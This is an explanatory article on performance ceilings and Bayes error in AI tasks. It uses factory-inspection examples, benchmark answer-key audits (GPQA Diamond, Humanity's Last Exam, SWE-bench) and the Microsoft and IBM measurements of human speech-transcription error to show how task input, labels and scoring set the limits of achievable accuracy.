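# Performance ceilings in AI tasks: when unavoidable error limits machines to near human level

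## What a performance ceiling is

A performance ceiling is the best score that any system, human or machine, could reach on a task. For some tasks, such as addition, the ceiling is a perfect score, because each problem has one right answer that anyone can find by calculating carefully enough. Other tasks have a lower ceiling. A recording may be so noisy that the sounds fit two different sentences equally well, and then even the most skilled listener can only guess between them. Whether a machine that has matched people at a task will stop near human level or keep improving depends on how far human performance is below the ceiling, and that gap varies greatly from task to task.

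### The best possible predictor

In a classification task, a system receives an input, such as a photograph, a recording or a patient's record, and must name its class. Often the input doesn't determine the class. For example, of a thousand machine parts that look identical to a camera, nine hundred may be sound and a hundred cracked. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, call the ideal predictor for such a task the pointwise Bayes predictor. It uses the true probability of each class given the input to choose the answer with the smallest expected loss, which is the most likely class if all mistakes are equally bad. For these thousand parts, it answers "sound" every time and is wrong a hundred times.

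The error rate of this predictor over all inputs is the Bayes error. The general formula, as *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) states it, is

Bayes error = E[1 − max P(c | x)]

where x is the input, P(c | x) is the probability of class c given that input, the maximum picks out the likeliest class, and E stands for the average over all inputs. With only two classes this is the average probability of the less likely one. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, expect low values for photographs of everyday things and higher ones for medical images, where even specialists disagree about the right label. The limit holds for expected error, so on a finite test a lucky system can do slightly better. Ishida and colleagues treat an error rate below the Bayes error as a warning that developers may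 have fitted their system to the test.

Suppose a factory wants to classify each part as sound or cracked from a photograph alone. Half of the photographs are sharp, and for each of these the more likely class has a probability of 0.99. The other half are blurred, and for each of these the more likely class has a probability of only 0.80. The best possible predictor errs on 1% of the sharp photographs and 20% of the blurred ones, so the Bayes error is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%.

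An inspector who errs on 12% of the parts has 1.5 percentage points of headroom, headroom being the gap between a stated human performance and the performance ceiling. However good machines become, none can be expected to beat this inspector by more than that on photographs of this kind. A new recruit who errs on 40% has 29.5 points, and a machine could remove nearly three quarters of the recruit's mistakes. (Knowing the probabilities is not quite enough to reach the ceiling, by the way. Someone who knew them all, but gave each answer as often as it was true instead of always giving the likeliest one, would err on about 17% of the parts.)

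### Reducible and irreducible error

The 10.5% is irreducible error, and any error beyond it is reducible. Separating the two helps engineers decide what to improve. Ng (2022) illustrates this with an invented speech recogniser in *Machine Learning Yearning*, a guide for people who build such systems. In 14% of the audio clips, there is so much noise that nobody can make out the words. The system errs on 15% of the clips it was trained on and 30% of new ones. Of those 30 points, 14 are unavoidable, 1 is the system's shortfall on its training clips, and 15 come from its failure to generalise to new clips. A bigger model would help reduce the 1 point and more training data the 15, so the engineers should collect data. If a perfect score were possible, the same 15% error on the training clips would be a serious fault, and a bigger model might be the better choice.

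Writers on machine learning often call the irreducible part aleatoric (due to chance) and the reducible part epistemic (due to lack of knowledge). Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a person who speaks no Swahili and may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as about how a coin will land. Checking a dictionary would remove the uncertainty about the word, but not about the toss.

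Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, found that researchers use the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several distinct mathematical quantities each. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes a disagreement that bears directly on ceilings. Some authors count as irreducible any error that a given type of model cannot eliminate, while others count only the error that remains because the input lacks the necessary information. A limit on one type of model is not a performance ceiling, since another type may do better.

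Some reducible error cannot be reduced by adding more of the same kind of data. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with a small construction that can be pictured with cards. Every training example is a red card whose label is decided by a coin flip. The test card is blue, and all blue cards share one label. The Bayes error on blue cards is zero, but a system trained only on red cards errs half of the time, however many red cards it is trained on. One labelled blue card removes the error. So a machine that stops improving when given more of the same data may have learned all it can from those data and still be far below the task's ceiling.

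### What moves a ceiling

Suppose the factory inspectors add an ultrasound reading for every part with a blurred photograph. For three quarters of these parts, the reading raises the probability of the class that was more likely from the photograph alone to 1.0. For the remaining quarter, it lowers that probability to 0.2, so the other class becomes more likely, at 0.8. The average is still 0.80, as it has to be. The best possible predictor now reverses its answer on that quarter and errs on 20% of it.

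| Parts | Share of all parts | Error of the best predictor | Contribution to Bayes error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Photograph only** | | | |
| Sharp photograph | 50% | 1% | 0.5 points |
| Blurred photograph | 50% | 20% | 10 points |
| Total | 100% | | 10.5% |
| **With the ultrasound reading** | | | |
| Sharp photograph | 50% | 1% | 0.5 points |
| Blurred, reading confirms | 37.5% | 0% | 0 points |
| Blurred, reading contradicts | 12.5% | 20% | 2.5 points |
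| Total | 100% | | 3% |

The parts and their cracks haven't changed, so the 10.5% error was irreducible only when judging from photographs. If the inspector with 12% error still works from photographs alone, they are now 9 points short of the ceiling instead of 1.5.

Extra information can never lower a ceiling, because the best possible predictor can ignore it. It can make a single case less certain. For example, one more detail about a customer can make a sale that looked nearly impossible seem possible, so *JUCAL* (2026) claims a gain only on average. Extra information can also make a real system perform worse. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that each added measurement makes a model harder to fit and increases the amount of data it needs, so reducible error may grow while irreducible error shrinks.

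In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024), who write about forecasting people's lives, argue that claims about predictability are "entirely conditional on information sets". Outcomes that nobody can predict from today's surveys may become predictable with better records. They use "predictive ceiling" for the accuracy possible with perfect measurements of everything relevant, and they conclude that nobody can know where it lies. Researchers can sometimes estimate the ceiling for one stated input. However, for a system that labels emotions, *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) reports that the choice of estimator decides whether the system seems to have reached its ceiling.

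The definition of a right answer matters as much as the input. Yan and Rahal note that asking whether somebody will have a child, instead of when, changes how much of the error is irreducible. In Ng's letter *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2*, two people look at pictures of phones and mark each phone as scratched or not. They disagree on one phone in ten, so if one person's marks serve as the answer key, the other scores 90%. Both ignore scratches under 1 mm and count those over 3 mm, so they disagree only about the ones in between. Once they agree on a threshold of 1.5 mm, human scores go up even though the people see no better than before, and machines that learn from the more consistent labels also score higher.

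The ceiling also depends on how performance is scored. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that the proper measure of uncertainty follows from the loss, the rule that sets the penalty for each mistake. Squared error leads to variance, and a logarithmic penalty leads to entropy. Suppose the factory asks for probabilities instead of verdicts and grades them by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, where lower is better. From photographs alone, the best reachable score is about 0.085. Suppose a cheap test then divides the blurred photographs evenly into parts whose likeliest class has a probability of 0.9 and parts where it has 0.7. The Bayes error stays at 10.5%, because the likeliest class is unchanged for every part. The best Brier score improves to about 0.080, so the test's value depends on which measure the factory uses.

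A performance ceiling depends on the task's input, what counts as a right answer and how answers are scored. A claim that machines have reached "the limit" in medicine or speech is incomplete unless it specifies all three.

### Who counts as human level

Headroom also depends on how human level is defined. Ng imagines a task of diagnosis from x-ray images in which a person with a little basic training errs on 15% of the images, a junior doctor on 10%, an experienced doctor on 5%, and a small team of doctors discussing each image on 2%. A machine with 4% error would outperform each of the individuals but not the team. In a lecture, *Understanding Human Level Performance*, Ng advises choosing the definition by its purpose. A single doctor may be the right standard for deciding whether to deploy a system, while the best team may be the right one for estimating the Bayes error.

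According to *Deriving a Quantitative Relationship Between Resolution and Human Classification Error* (2019), practitioners commonly take the lowest error that human experts achieve as a good approximation of the Bayes error. Strictly, it is only an upper bound. If the team's error is 2%, the Bayes error is at most 2%, but it could be 1.9% or zero. Treating the human figure as the ceiling assumes that the best experts have no room for improvement, which is what is in doubt.

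The spread among people is wide even without teams. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, treats human level as a range from an ordinary person to Einstein and asks how long machines will take to cross it. Human scores also depend on which questions are chosen. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of things that people find easy, four people independently answered each of 315 candidate questions using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. They were right 80.3% of the time. The researchers then selected 136 questions that at least three of the four had solved, and on these the same sort of person was right 90.8% of the time. A reviewer attributed every remaining miss to human error rather than ambiguous wording, so individuals had about 9 points of headroom on questions that took them a minute each. A majority vote of the four would have had no headroom because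 of how the researchers chose the questions.

Proposals for a standard human comparison group differ. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the machine. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used professionals with about five years of relevant experience, who succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at short tasks but only 286 of 558 attempts at the rest. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) would replace the single figure for human performance with an estimate of the share of the world's population that could answer a given question. No single group suits every purpose, but readers don't need a standard group if the test report is detailed enough. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting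 standard for AI evaluations, asks evaluators to report the number of people, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how much time they had.

### Near the ceiling or far below it

AI forecasters care about the height of the ceiling because it determines what they should expect after parity, the point at which a machine's score matches a stated human level on the same test. If the ceiling is close to human level, more computing power and data will barely improve the machine's score on that task. If it is far above, the machine may pass human level without slowing down.

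Human performance can therefore be near the ceiling, like the factory inspector's, or far below it, like the new recruit's. Forecasters want to know which is true of the best human experts in a given field. *Scaling Laws and Likely Limits to AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a general argument that they are far below it, calling it "shockingly convenient" to suppose that a limit on intelligence lies below or close to the human level. That argument is hard to reject for intelligence in general, but it is weaker for a single task, because a ceiling near human performance requires no coincidence when the outcome depends largely on chance or the answer key is itself a human judgement. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree about whether people are already near the limit in two tasks of this kind, forecasting world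 events and persuasion.

Test scores can show that a ceiling is above human level more easily than they can show that it is at human level. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Romero and colleagues put experts in the relevant field at about 70% and leading models at 85 to 88%. Unless the models had seen the answers, the ceiling is at least 15 points above the experts' score. A machine that stalls at human level is much weaker evidence that the ceiling is there. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 standard tests of language models, using the highest score any model had reached as a stand-in for the ceiling. They caution that when the leading models cluster at a low score, their scores may spread out again once a new kind of model arrives.

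## Four sources of unavoidable error

Unavoidable error has four main sources. The input may lack information, the outcome may depend on chance, the question may have more than one defensible answer, and the answer key may contain mistakes. *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that warns developers when their target accuracy is out of reach for the data they have. A better model won't help in that case, but cleaning the data, collecting it differently or redefining the task might, depending on the source of the error.

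### Information lost from the input

Suppose a factory tests its parts by tapping them and measuring the pitch. Sound parts ring at 1,000 Hz, cracked parts ring at 990 Hz, and half of the parts are cracked. The meter's readings scatter around the true pitch in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 Hz. With one reading per part, the best rule is to call a part cracked if the reading is below 995 Hz. This rule still misclassifies 16% of the parts, because a reading of, say, 994 Hz can come from either kind.

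A better sensor lowers the limit. If the meter were twice as precise, the best possible error would fall to 2.3%. Averaging four independent readings from the original meter would lower it by the same amount, but processing a single reading more cleverly would not lower it at all. Similarly, if a blur turns two different scenes into the same picture, sharpening the picture cannot reveal which scene was photographed.

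Missing context has the same effect as noise. A clip of a single word can't show whether the speaker said "night" or "knight", but the rest of the sentence usually can.

Repeating a measurement helps only if the error comes from noise in the measurement. If some cracked parts actually ring at 1,000 Hz, the same pitch as intact parts, the factory can't tell them apart by repeating the reading and needs a different kind of test, such as ultrasound.

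### Chance in the process

Sometimes the input records the present perfectly, but the answer depends on future events. Suppose each part has a 10% chance of breaking within a year, depending on the loads customers will put on it. Even the best possible predictor will then be wrong about one part in ten.

Earlier and finer measurement can lower such a limit if the causes are already present. A microscope may reveal tiny flaws in some parts, and a sensor that records loads from the first day may show which parts are under strain long before they break. Either would separate the riskier parts from the safer ones. How much better measurement can help depends on the process. According to standard physics, no measurement of a radioactive atom can reveal when it will decay. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow until the forecast is no longer useful.

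Changing the question can also help. If there are 10,000 of these parts and each breaks or survives independently of the others, usually between 940 and 1,060 will break. A forecaster can therefore predict the total quite well without knowing which parts will break.

### Ambiguity about the right answer

People may have all the relevant information and still disagree about the answer. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) studied this in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, using a task where annotators read a short context and judge whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. They took 3,113 examples from two standard tests, SNLI and MNLI, choosing ones on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. They added 1,532 examples from αNLI, a related test in which annotators choose the more likely of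 two explanations. A hundred new annotators then labelled each example, producing ChaosNLI, a dataset with 464,500 labels.

Careless annotators would also produce disagreement, so the researchers screened for them. Applicants had to get five easy examples right before they could start. After that, about one in ten examples was a hidden check with a known answer, and anyone whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75% lost access to the task.

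Much of the disagreement persisted. One example describes a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, followed by the statement that the person is falling to safety. Fifty annotators called the statement definitely correct and fifty chose "neither". Slips can't explain such an even split among people who got about 92% of the easy examples right. If one randomly chosen annotator's label were used as the correct answer for this example, no system could expect to match it more than half the time.

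Other cases that look ambiguous only need more annotators. Suppose 60% of people would choose one answer and 40% the other. Five random annotators would pick the less popular answer by majority vote 32% of the time, but a hundred would do so less than 3% of the time. In ChaosNLI, the majority label from the new annotations differed from the original label on 25% of the SNLI examples and 32% of the MNLI examples. ChaosNLI covered only the examples with the closest votes, but the changes still amount to about 4% and 5% of the full sets.

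Nie and colleagues also had a second crowd of a hundred annotators label 200 randomly chosen examples from each test. The two crowds' majority answers matched on 97% of examples from αNLI, 94% from SNLI and 86% from MNLI. So even the majority vote of a hundred people would score only 86% on these MNLI examples if another hundred people's majority vote were the answer key.

Defining the task more precisely can remove some of this error. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) classifies the likely causes of disagreement on 450 ChaosNLI examples. One cause is that some annotators accept conclusions that are probable but not certain. This seems to be the cause in the parachute example, and telling annotators whether to accept probable conclusions might resolve the disagreement.

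Researchers can also keep the disagreement and change the scoring. They can use soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each answer, and score a system by how closely its probabilities match those shares. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses ChaosNLI in this way. The right answer to the parachute example is then 50–50. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible), the second crowd's shares differed from the first crowd's by 0.04 to 0.07, so the ceiling on this measure is close to perfect.

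### Mistakes in the answer key

A question with one clear answer may still have the wrong answer in the key. Consider a task with two classes, a system that errs on a share e of the items and a key that errs on a share k, and assume that the two err independently. The system loses a point whenever it disagrees with the key, which happens when exactly one of them is wrong. (If both are wrong, they agree, because there is only one wrong answer to give.) The observed error is therefore

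e(1 − k) + k(1 − e) = e + k − 2ek

With e = 2% and k = 4%, there are four cases:

| | Key right | Key wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **System right** | 94.08% (scored as right) | 3.92% (scored as wrong) |
| **System wrong** | 1.92% (scored as wrong) | 0.08% (scored as right) |

The observed error is 1.92% + 3.92% = 5.84%, nearly three times the true error. A flawless system would still show an error of 4%, so anyone who trusted this key would see accuracy approaching a limit of 96% and might attribute that limit to the task. Correcting the key would raise the limit to 100% without any change to the system.

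Renggli and colleagues give a version for any number of classes, C. Replacing a random share ρ of the labels with labels drawn at random raises the Bayes error from R to R + ρ(1 − 1/C − R). With two classes, half of the replacements are correct by chance, so k = ρ/2, which gives the formula above. With ten classes, replacing 10% of the labels raises a Bayes error of 2% to 10.8%. Renggli and colleagues caution that real annotators make more mistakes on classes that are hard to tell apart, so a formula for random mistakes is only a first approximation.

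The usual way to check an answer key is to have two people label the same items. If their errors are independent and small, they disagree at about the sum of their error rates. Two annotators who each err on 4% of the items disagree on 7.68%, and half of that is nearly the right error rate for each. But the check misses errors they share. Suppose faulty instructions lead both to mislabel another 3% of the items in the same way. Each now errs on almost 7%, but they disagree on slightly fewer items than before.

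*TamilEOT* (Santhoshkumar, 2026) shows that a plausible labelling rule can produce an unreliable answer key. The dataset contains 18,485 clips from 116 telephone conversations in Tamil, and the task is to judge at each pause whether the speaker has finished. Software that talks on the phone needs this judgement to avoid interrupting people. Santhoshkumar first labelled the clips by rule, marking the speaker as "finished" if the other person then took over and "unfinished" if the pause fell inside a single segment of the written transcript. A listener then judged 197 clips without seeing the labels, and agreed with 95.9% of the "finished" labels but only 44.4% of the "unfinished" ones. The rule for "unfinished" did not separate whether an utterance is complete from whether the speaker intends to go on. Somebody who pauses between two sentences may have completed an utterance while still intending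 to speak.

Santhoshkumar then had an AI model that can process audio relabel every clip, for $5.69. The new labels matched the old rule on 62.3% of the test clips, and their estimated accuracy is 99.3% on those clips, 93.5% on the rest, and 97.1% overall. The best detector agreed with the labels on 86.13% of the test clips, about 11 points below the labels' estimated accuracy. Mistakes in the labels therefore explain only a small part of the detector's error, and it still has room to improve. The 97.1% is uncertain because it rests on one person's judgement of 197 clips. That listener was wrong on at least three clips, where all seven AI models that Santhoshkumar tried had disagreed with the listener and listening again showed that the models were right.

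Wrong labels can also hold a system back during training, and the resulting plateau is easily mistaken for a ceiling. For a decade, the standard systems for deciding which dictionary sense a word has in a given sentence had scored between 79% and 83%. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports that correcting the test labels raised the scores of leading language models by ten points but barely helped these older systems. Retraining three of the older systems on corrected labels, with no other change, raised their scores by several points. Some error remained because the dictionary draws finer distinctions than people can apply consistently, a problem that coarser categories might fix but new labels can't.

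### Audits of language-model tests

As language models improve, faulty questions make up a growing share of the ones they get wrong, and researchers have begun to audit the answer keys. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) searched nine widely used tests for questions with suspicious patterns of model answers, which experts then reviewed. Up to 84% of the flagged questions were faulty. Some were ambiguous, some had a wrong answer in the key, and some had a faulty automatic grader, which might, for instance, reject "4.00" when the answer in the key was "4".

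Estimates of the share of flawed questions in GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions on which models overtook experts, are fairly low. The research group Epoch AI, as cited by LabIndex, estimates that 5 to 10% of the questions are invalid and puts the ceiling at about 95%. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flags 6 of 165 questions because stronger models converge on an answer that differs from the key. The key may still be right in these cases, because the question writers deliberately included plausible wrong answers, which may have misled the stronger models.

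Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields, has more serious problems. The paper that introduced it, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reports that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. For *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts checked every question with the help of AI models. They confirmed 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. One question was about a method for speeding up language models in which a small model drafts text and a large one accepts or rejects it. If the same model plays both roles, the expected acceptance rate is exactly 1, but the answer key gave it as less than 1.

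Many of the revisions changed only the written explanation of an answer, which doesn't affect scores. On questions where the team changed the problem or the answer, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52%, and on the whole exam it rose from 33% to 43%. If the entire gain came from those questions, they make up about a quarter of the exam, and most of the other models' scores imply a similar share. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because AI models helped find the faults and suggest repairs, which could have moved the answer key towards answers that models already tended to give.

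Programming tests usually grade answers with automated checks instead of a written key. In SWE-bench Verified, models must fix 500 real faults in open-source software, and a fix counts as correct if it passes checks that the model can't see. Three engineers reviewed each task before it entered the set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of 138 tasks that an earlier model had failed to solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Some checks required details that the task didn't specify, such as the name of a new function. Others tested for repairs that the task description didn't mention. About 82 tasks were flawed, or 16% of the full set. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, the ceiling was about 84%, and the best model had already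 reached 80.9%.

The checks also pass some bad work. *TestJack* (2026) reports an audit that rejected 61 of 805 solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified, lowering the overall success rate from 80.5% to 74.4%. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a similar project, SWE-ABS. Its stricter checks rejected about 20% of the previously passing solutions from the 30 leading entries, and all 30 entries changed rank.

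An answer key that rejects correct answers lowers the ceiling, because even a perfect system loses points. Accepting wrong answers raises the scores of weaker systems but leaves the ceiling unchanged, since a perfect system gives no wrong answers. The share of faulty questions in a test is therefore a poor guide to its ceiling. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, are broken. The best models had already scored 80.3%, above the 70% ceiling that this estimate would suggest. This is partly because some of the broken tasks have checks that are too lenient, which was the human reviewers' most common verdict for 9.4% of all the tasks. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after the audit. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026)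 has since repaired or discarded faulty tasks, keeping 642 of the original 731.

### Scoring above the apparent ceiling

The formula for observed error assumes that the system and the key err independently. If they tend to err on the same items, the system's score can rise above the apparent ceiling of 1 − k. Without the assumption of independence, the formula for two classes is

observed error = e + k − 2b

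where b is the share of items on which both are wrong.

Suppose the annotators who made a factory's answer key miss every crack shorter than 1 mm, and 4% of parts have such cracks. An inspector who finds every crack scores 96%, even though all her answers are correct. A system trained on the same annotators' labels will also call those parts sound. Its e, k and b are all 4%, so its observed error is zero and it scores 100%. A key's mistakes limit everyone's score only if nobody can predict them from the input. When the mistakes are predictable, a system can score higher by copying them.

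This could happen with the Tamil dataset, because the same AI model labelled both the training and test clips. Santhoshkumar warns that a score much above 97.1% would mean that the detector was reproducing the labeller's errors. It may already have happened to a small extent on GPQA Diamond. When Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page stopped tracking the test in September 2026, the top score was 95.45%, slightly above the estimated ceiling. The estimate may be a little too low, or a model trained on many exam questions might recognise a common misconception or a misprint and give the answer that the question writer had in mind.

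Memorising an answer key has the same effect as learning its habits. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks, worth 6 points on the test, that the auditors considered almost impossible. One task's hidden checks required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that the software's developers had added a setting of that name around version 4.1, which it could have learned only from material published after the original fix. Researchers can measure how much of a high score comes from imitation or memory by having different people write a new key for new questions of the same kind. This would still miss any habit that the new annotators share with the old ones.

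## How the human error rate in speech recognition was measured

Speech recognition is the automatic conversion of recorded speech into text. In 2016, a team at Microsoft reported that its system transcribed telephone conversations as accurately as professional transcribers. A few months later, a team at IBM had other professionals transcribe the same recordings, and the best of them made fewer errors than either company's system. Both systems are now obsolete, but the two human measurements still matter because they gave quite different results despite using the same recordings and answer key.

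### Word error rate

Researchers usually score a transcript by its word error rate (WER). They align it with a reference transcript, which serves as the answer key, and count the wrong words (substitutions, S), the missing words (deletions, D) and the extra words (insertions, I). They then divide the total by N, the number of words in the reference:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

The error rate can exceed 100% because a transcript can contain any number of extra words (McGuire, 2025, *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*).

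Before counting, the scorers remove differences that they don't regard as errors. Suppose the reference reads "uh-huh i think we're going to meet uh on friday" and a machine's transcript reads "mhm i think that we are gonna eat friday". Compared word for word, the machine has made seven errors in ten words, a WER of 70%. But the rules for the standard telephone test treat "uh-huh" and "mhm" as the same acknowledgement and make hesitations such as "uh" optional. Scorers also write out contractions and reduced forms, so "we're" becomes "we are" and "gonna" becomes "going to". The alignment then looks like this:

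| Reference | uh-huh | i | think | | we | are | going | to | meet | (uh) | on | friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine** | mhm | i | think | that | we | are | going | to | eat | | | friday |
| **Score** | right | right | right | extra | right | right | right | right | wrong | free | missing | right |

Three errors remain. Without the optional "uh", the written-out reference has ten words, so the WER is 30%.

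Leaving out a hesitation doesn't count as an error, but writing "uh-huh" where the speaker said "uh" counts as a substitution. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft therefore deleted every hesitation from their system's output before scoring it.

### Telephone calls without a true transcript

Both companies used 40 telephone conversations from a test that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran in 2000. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *2000 HUB5 English Evaluation Speech* (2002) describes their sources. Twenty came from Switchboard, a collection of calls in which a robot operator connected recruited speakers who didn't know each other and announced a topic. The other twenty came from CallHome, a collection of unscripted calls between friends and relatives, who talk more casually and leave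 more unexplained. Each half contains about 21,500 words, so one percentage point of WER is about 215 errors. The best single system that NIST (2000) scored on these calls had a WER of 25.4%.

When somebody reads a text aloud, the text provides an answer key that doesn't depend on any listener. McGuire cites a test on audiobooks in which paid online workers had a word error rate (WER) of 5.83% and the Deep Speech 2 system had 5.33%. A conversation has no such text, so the reference transcript records only what other people heard when they listened carefully. McGuire calls scoring human transcribers against it "somewhat circular". The human WER on these calls measures how often one group of listeners disagrees with another, and a transcriber who correctly hears a word that the reference has wrong is marked wrong.

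### Two measurements of the same recordings

Before 2016, researchers usually put the human error rate in transcribing telephone conversations at 4%. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, traced the figure to a paper that cited only a "personal communication" as its source.

To measure how well professionals do in their ordinary work, the Microsoft team added the test recordings, without comment, to a weekly batch of audio for a large transcription company. One person transcribed each segment from scratch, and a second listened again and corrected the transcript. Like the machine, they received short segments with one side of the conversation at a time, which separated the speakers clearly but hid what the other person had just said. The team then adjusted the human transcripts by trial and error to match the reference's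 style. Stolcke and Droppo, who both worked on the study, concede that this was "cheating" in the transcribers' favour.

*English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) describes IBM's more demanding procedure. The transcription company, Appen, knew about the experiment and chose people with good records on past projects. It familiarised them with the conventions of the Linguistic Data Consortium, which the reference transcripts follow. Three people transcribed the speech independently, listening three or four times and taking 12 to 14 hours for each hour of speech. A fourth, senior transcriber then checked all three transcripts, listening once or twice more. IBM scored the checked transcripts against the reference and used the best score as its figure for human performance.

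| | Switchboard WER | CallHome WER |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | | |
| Microsoft: two passes | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM: average of three, before checking | 5.7% | 7.9% |
| IBM: average of three, after checking | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| IBM: best of three, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| **Machines** | | |
| Microsoft, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Microsoft's and IBM's human error rates on Switchboard differ by 0.8 percentage points. Checking by IBM's fourth transcriber accounts for 0.4 points, choosing the best transcriber accounts for 0.2, and other differences account for the remaining 0.2. On CallHome, the gap is 4.5 points, and checking and choosing the best transcriber together explain only 1.1. The other 3.4 points existed before IBM's fourth transcriber checked the transcripts, even though Microsoft's figure already included a second pass.

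The transcribers' selection, training and time spent probably explain part of that gap. Another likely cause is that IBM's transcribers could listen to the whole conversation, as Stolcke and Droppo learned from the IBM team. That helps most when the speakers are friends or relatives, who mention people and events without explaining them. A name that is unintelligible in one segment may be clear in another. Because the two groups worked from different inputs, the performance ceiling was higher for IBM's transcribers than for Microsoft's.

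IBM's choice of the best transcriber also slightly favours people, because IBM used scores from the test itself and the top scorer probably had some luck. This matters little on Switchboard, where the runner-up was only 0.1 points behind.

Whether a machine had reached parity depended on which human error rate it was compared with. On Switchboard, IBM's system had a WER of 5.5%. That was better than Microsoft's transcribers and one of IBM's three, who had a WER of 5.6% after checking, but worse than IBM's best. On CallHome, the system beat Microsoft's transcribers by a percentage point, but all of IBM's transcribers beat it, even before checking. Microsoft's claim rested on small margins. Its system led the transcribers on Switchboard by about 20 words in more than 21,000, and Stolcke and Droppo found no statistically significant difference between the machine's WER and the transcribers'.

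For the journal version, the Microsoft team retitled its paper *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* and described its human benchmark as "commercial bulk transcription". That standard suits a company deciding whether to replace its transcription service with software, but it is a poor estimate of the lowest error people can achieve. Even IBM's figure is not the lowest achievable. Stolcke and Droppo suggest that more transcribers, or transcribers who could discuss their disagreements, would make fewer errors still, and they see no obvious place to "draw the line on human effort".

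Scoring choices alone can change the figures. Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, rescored Microsoft's human and machine transcripts. Their choices included counting a contraction as one word instead of two. They could not reproduce the original clean-up because Microsoft had not described it in detail. The rescored WER on Switchboard was 7.0% for people and 6.9% for the machine, and on CallHome it was 14.0% for people and 12.9% for the machine. All four figures are higher than Microsoft's published figures, and the machine's lead on CallHome grew from 0.3 points to 1.1.

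### Quick and careful transcription

The Linguistic Data Consortium, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania that produces language data for researchers, had already measured how much transcribers' effort matters. *Linguistic Resources for Effective, Affordable, Reusable Speech-to-Text* (Strassel, 2004) describes its two methods. Careful transcription, which the centre used for test data, took 40 hours or more for each hour of speech. Annotators marked the start and end of each speaker's turns, wrote down every word, and went through the recording again to check the text and revisit difficult passages. Senior transcribers then reviewed the result. Quick transcription, used for the thousands of hours of speech that developers needed to train their systems, took about five hours per hour of speech. Software divided the call into turns, and an annotator made a single pass.

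*Transcription Methods for Consistency, Volume and Efficiency* (Glenn, Strassel and colleagues, 2010) compared the methods and found that careful transcribers agreed with each other more than quick ones did. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (Zayats, Tran and colleagues, 2019) gives the figures for English telephone calls, where careful transcripts differed from each other on 4.1 to 4.5% of words and quick ones on 9.6%. Faster work can therefore more than double the disagreement. The percentages aren't directly comparable with Microsoft's and IBM's, because these calls came from a later NIST test of 76,000 words, drawn partly from Switchboard and partly from a similar collection called Fisher.

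If the careful transcribers made their mistakes independently, each got about 2% of the words wrong, about half the rate at which they disagreed. The 5.1% error rate measured for IBM's best transcriber also includes mistakes in the reference transcript. If that reference was as accurate as one of the careful transcripts, the transcriber's own error rate was about 3%. Both estimates would be higher if people tend to mishear the same mumbled sentences in the same way.

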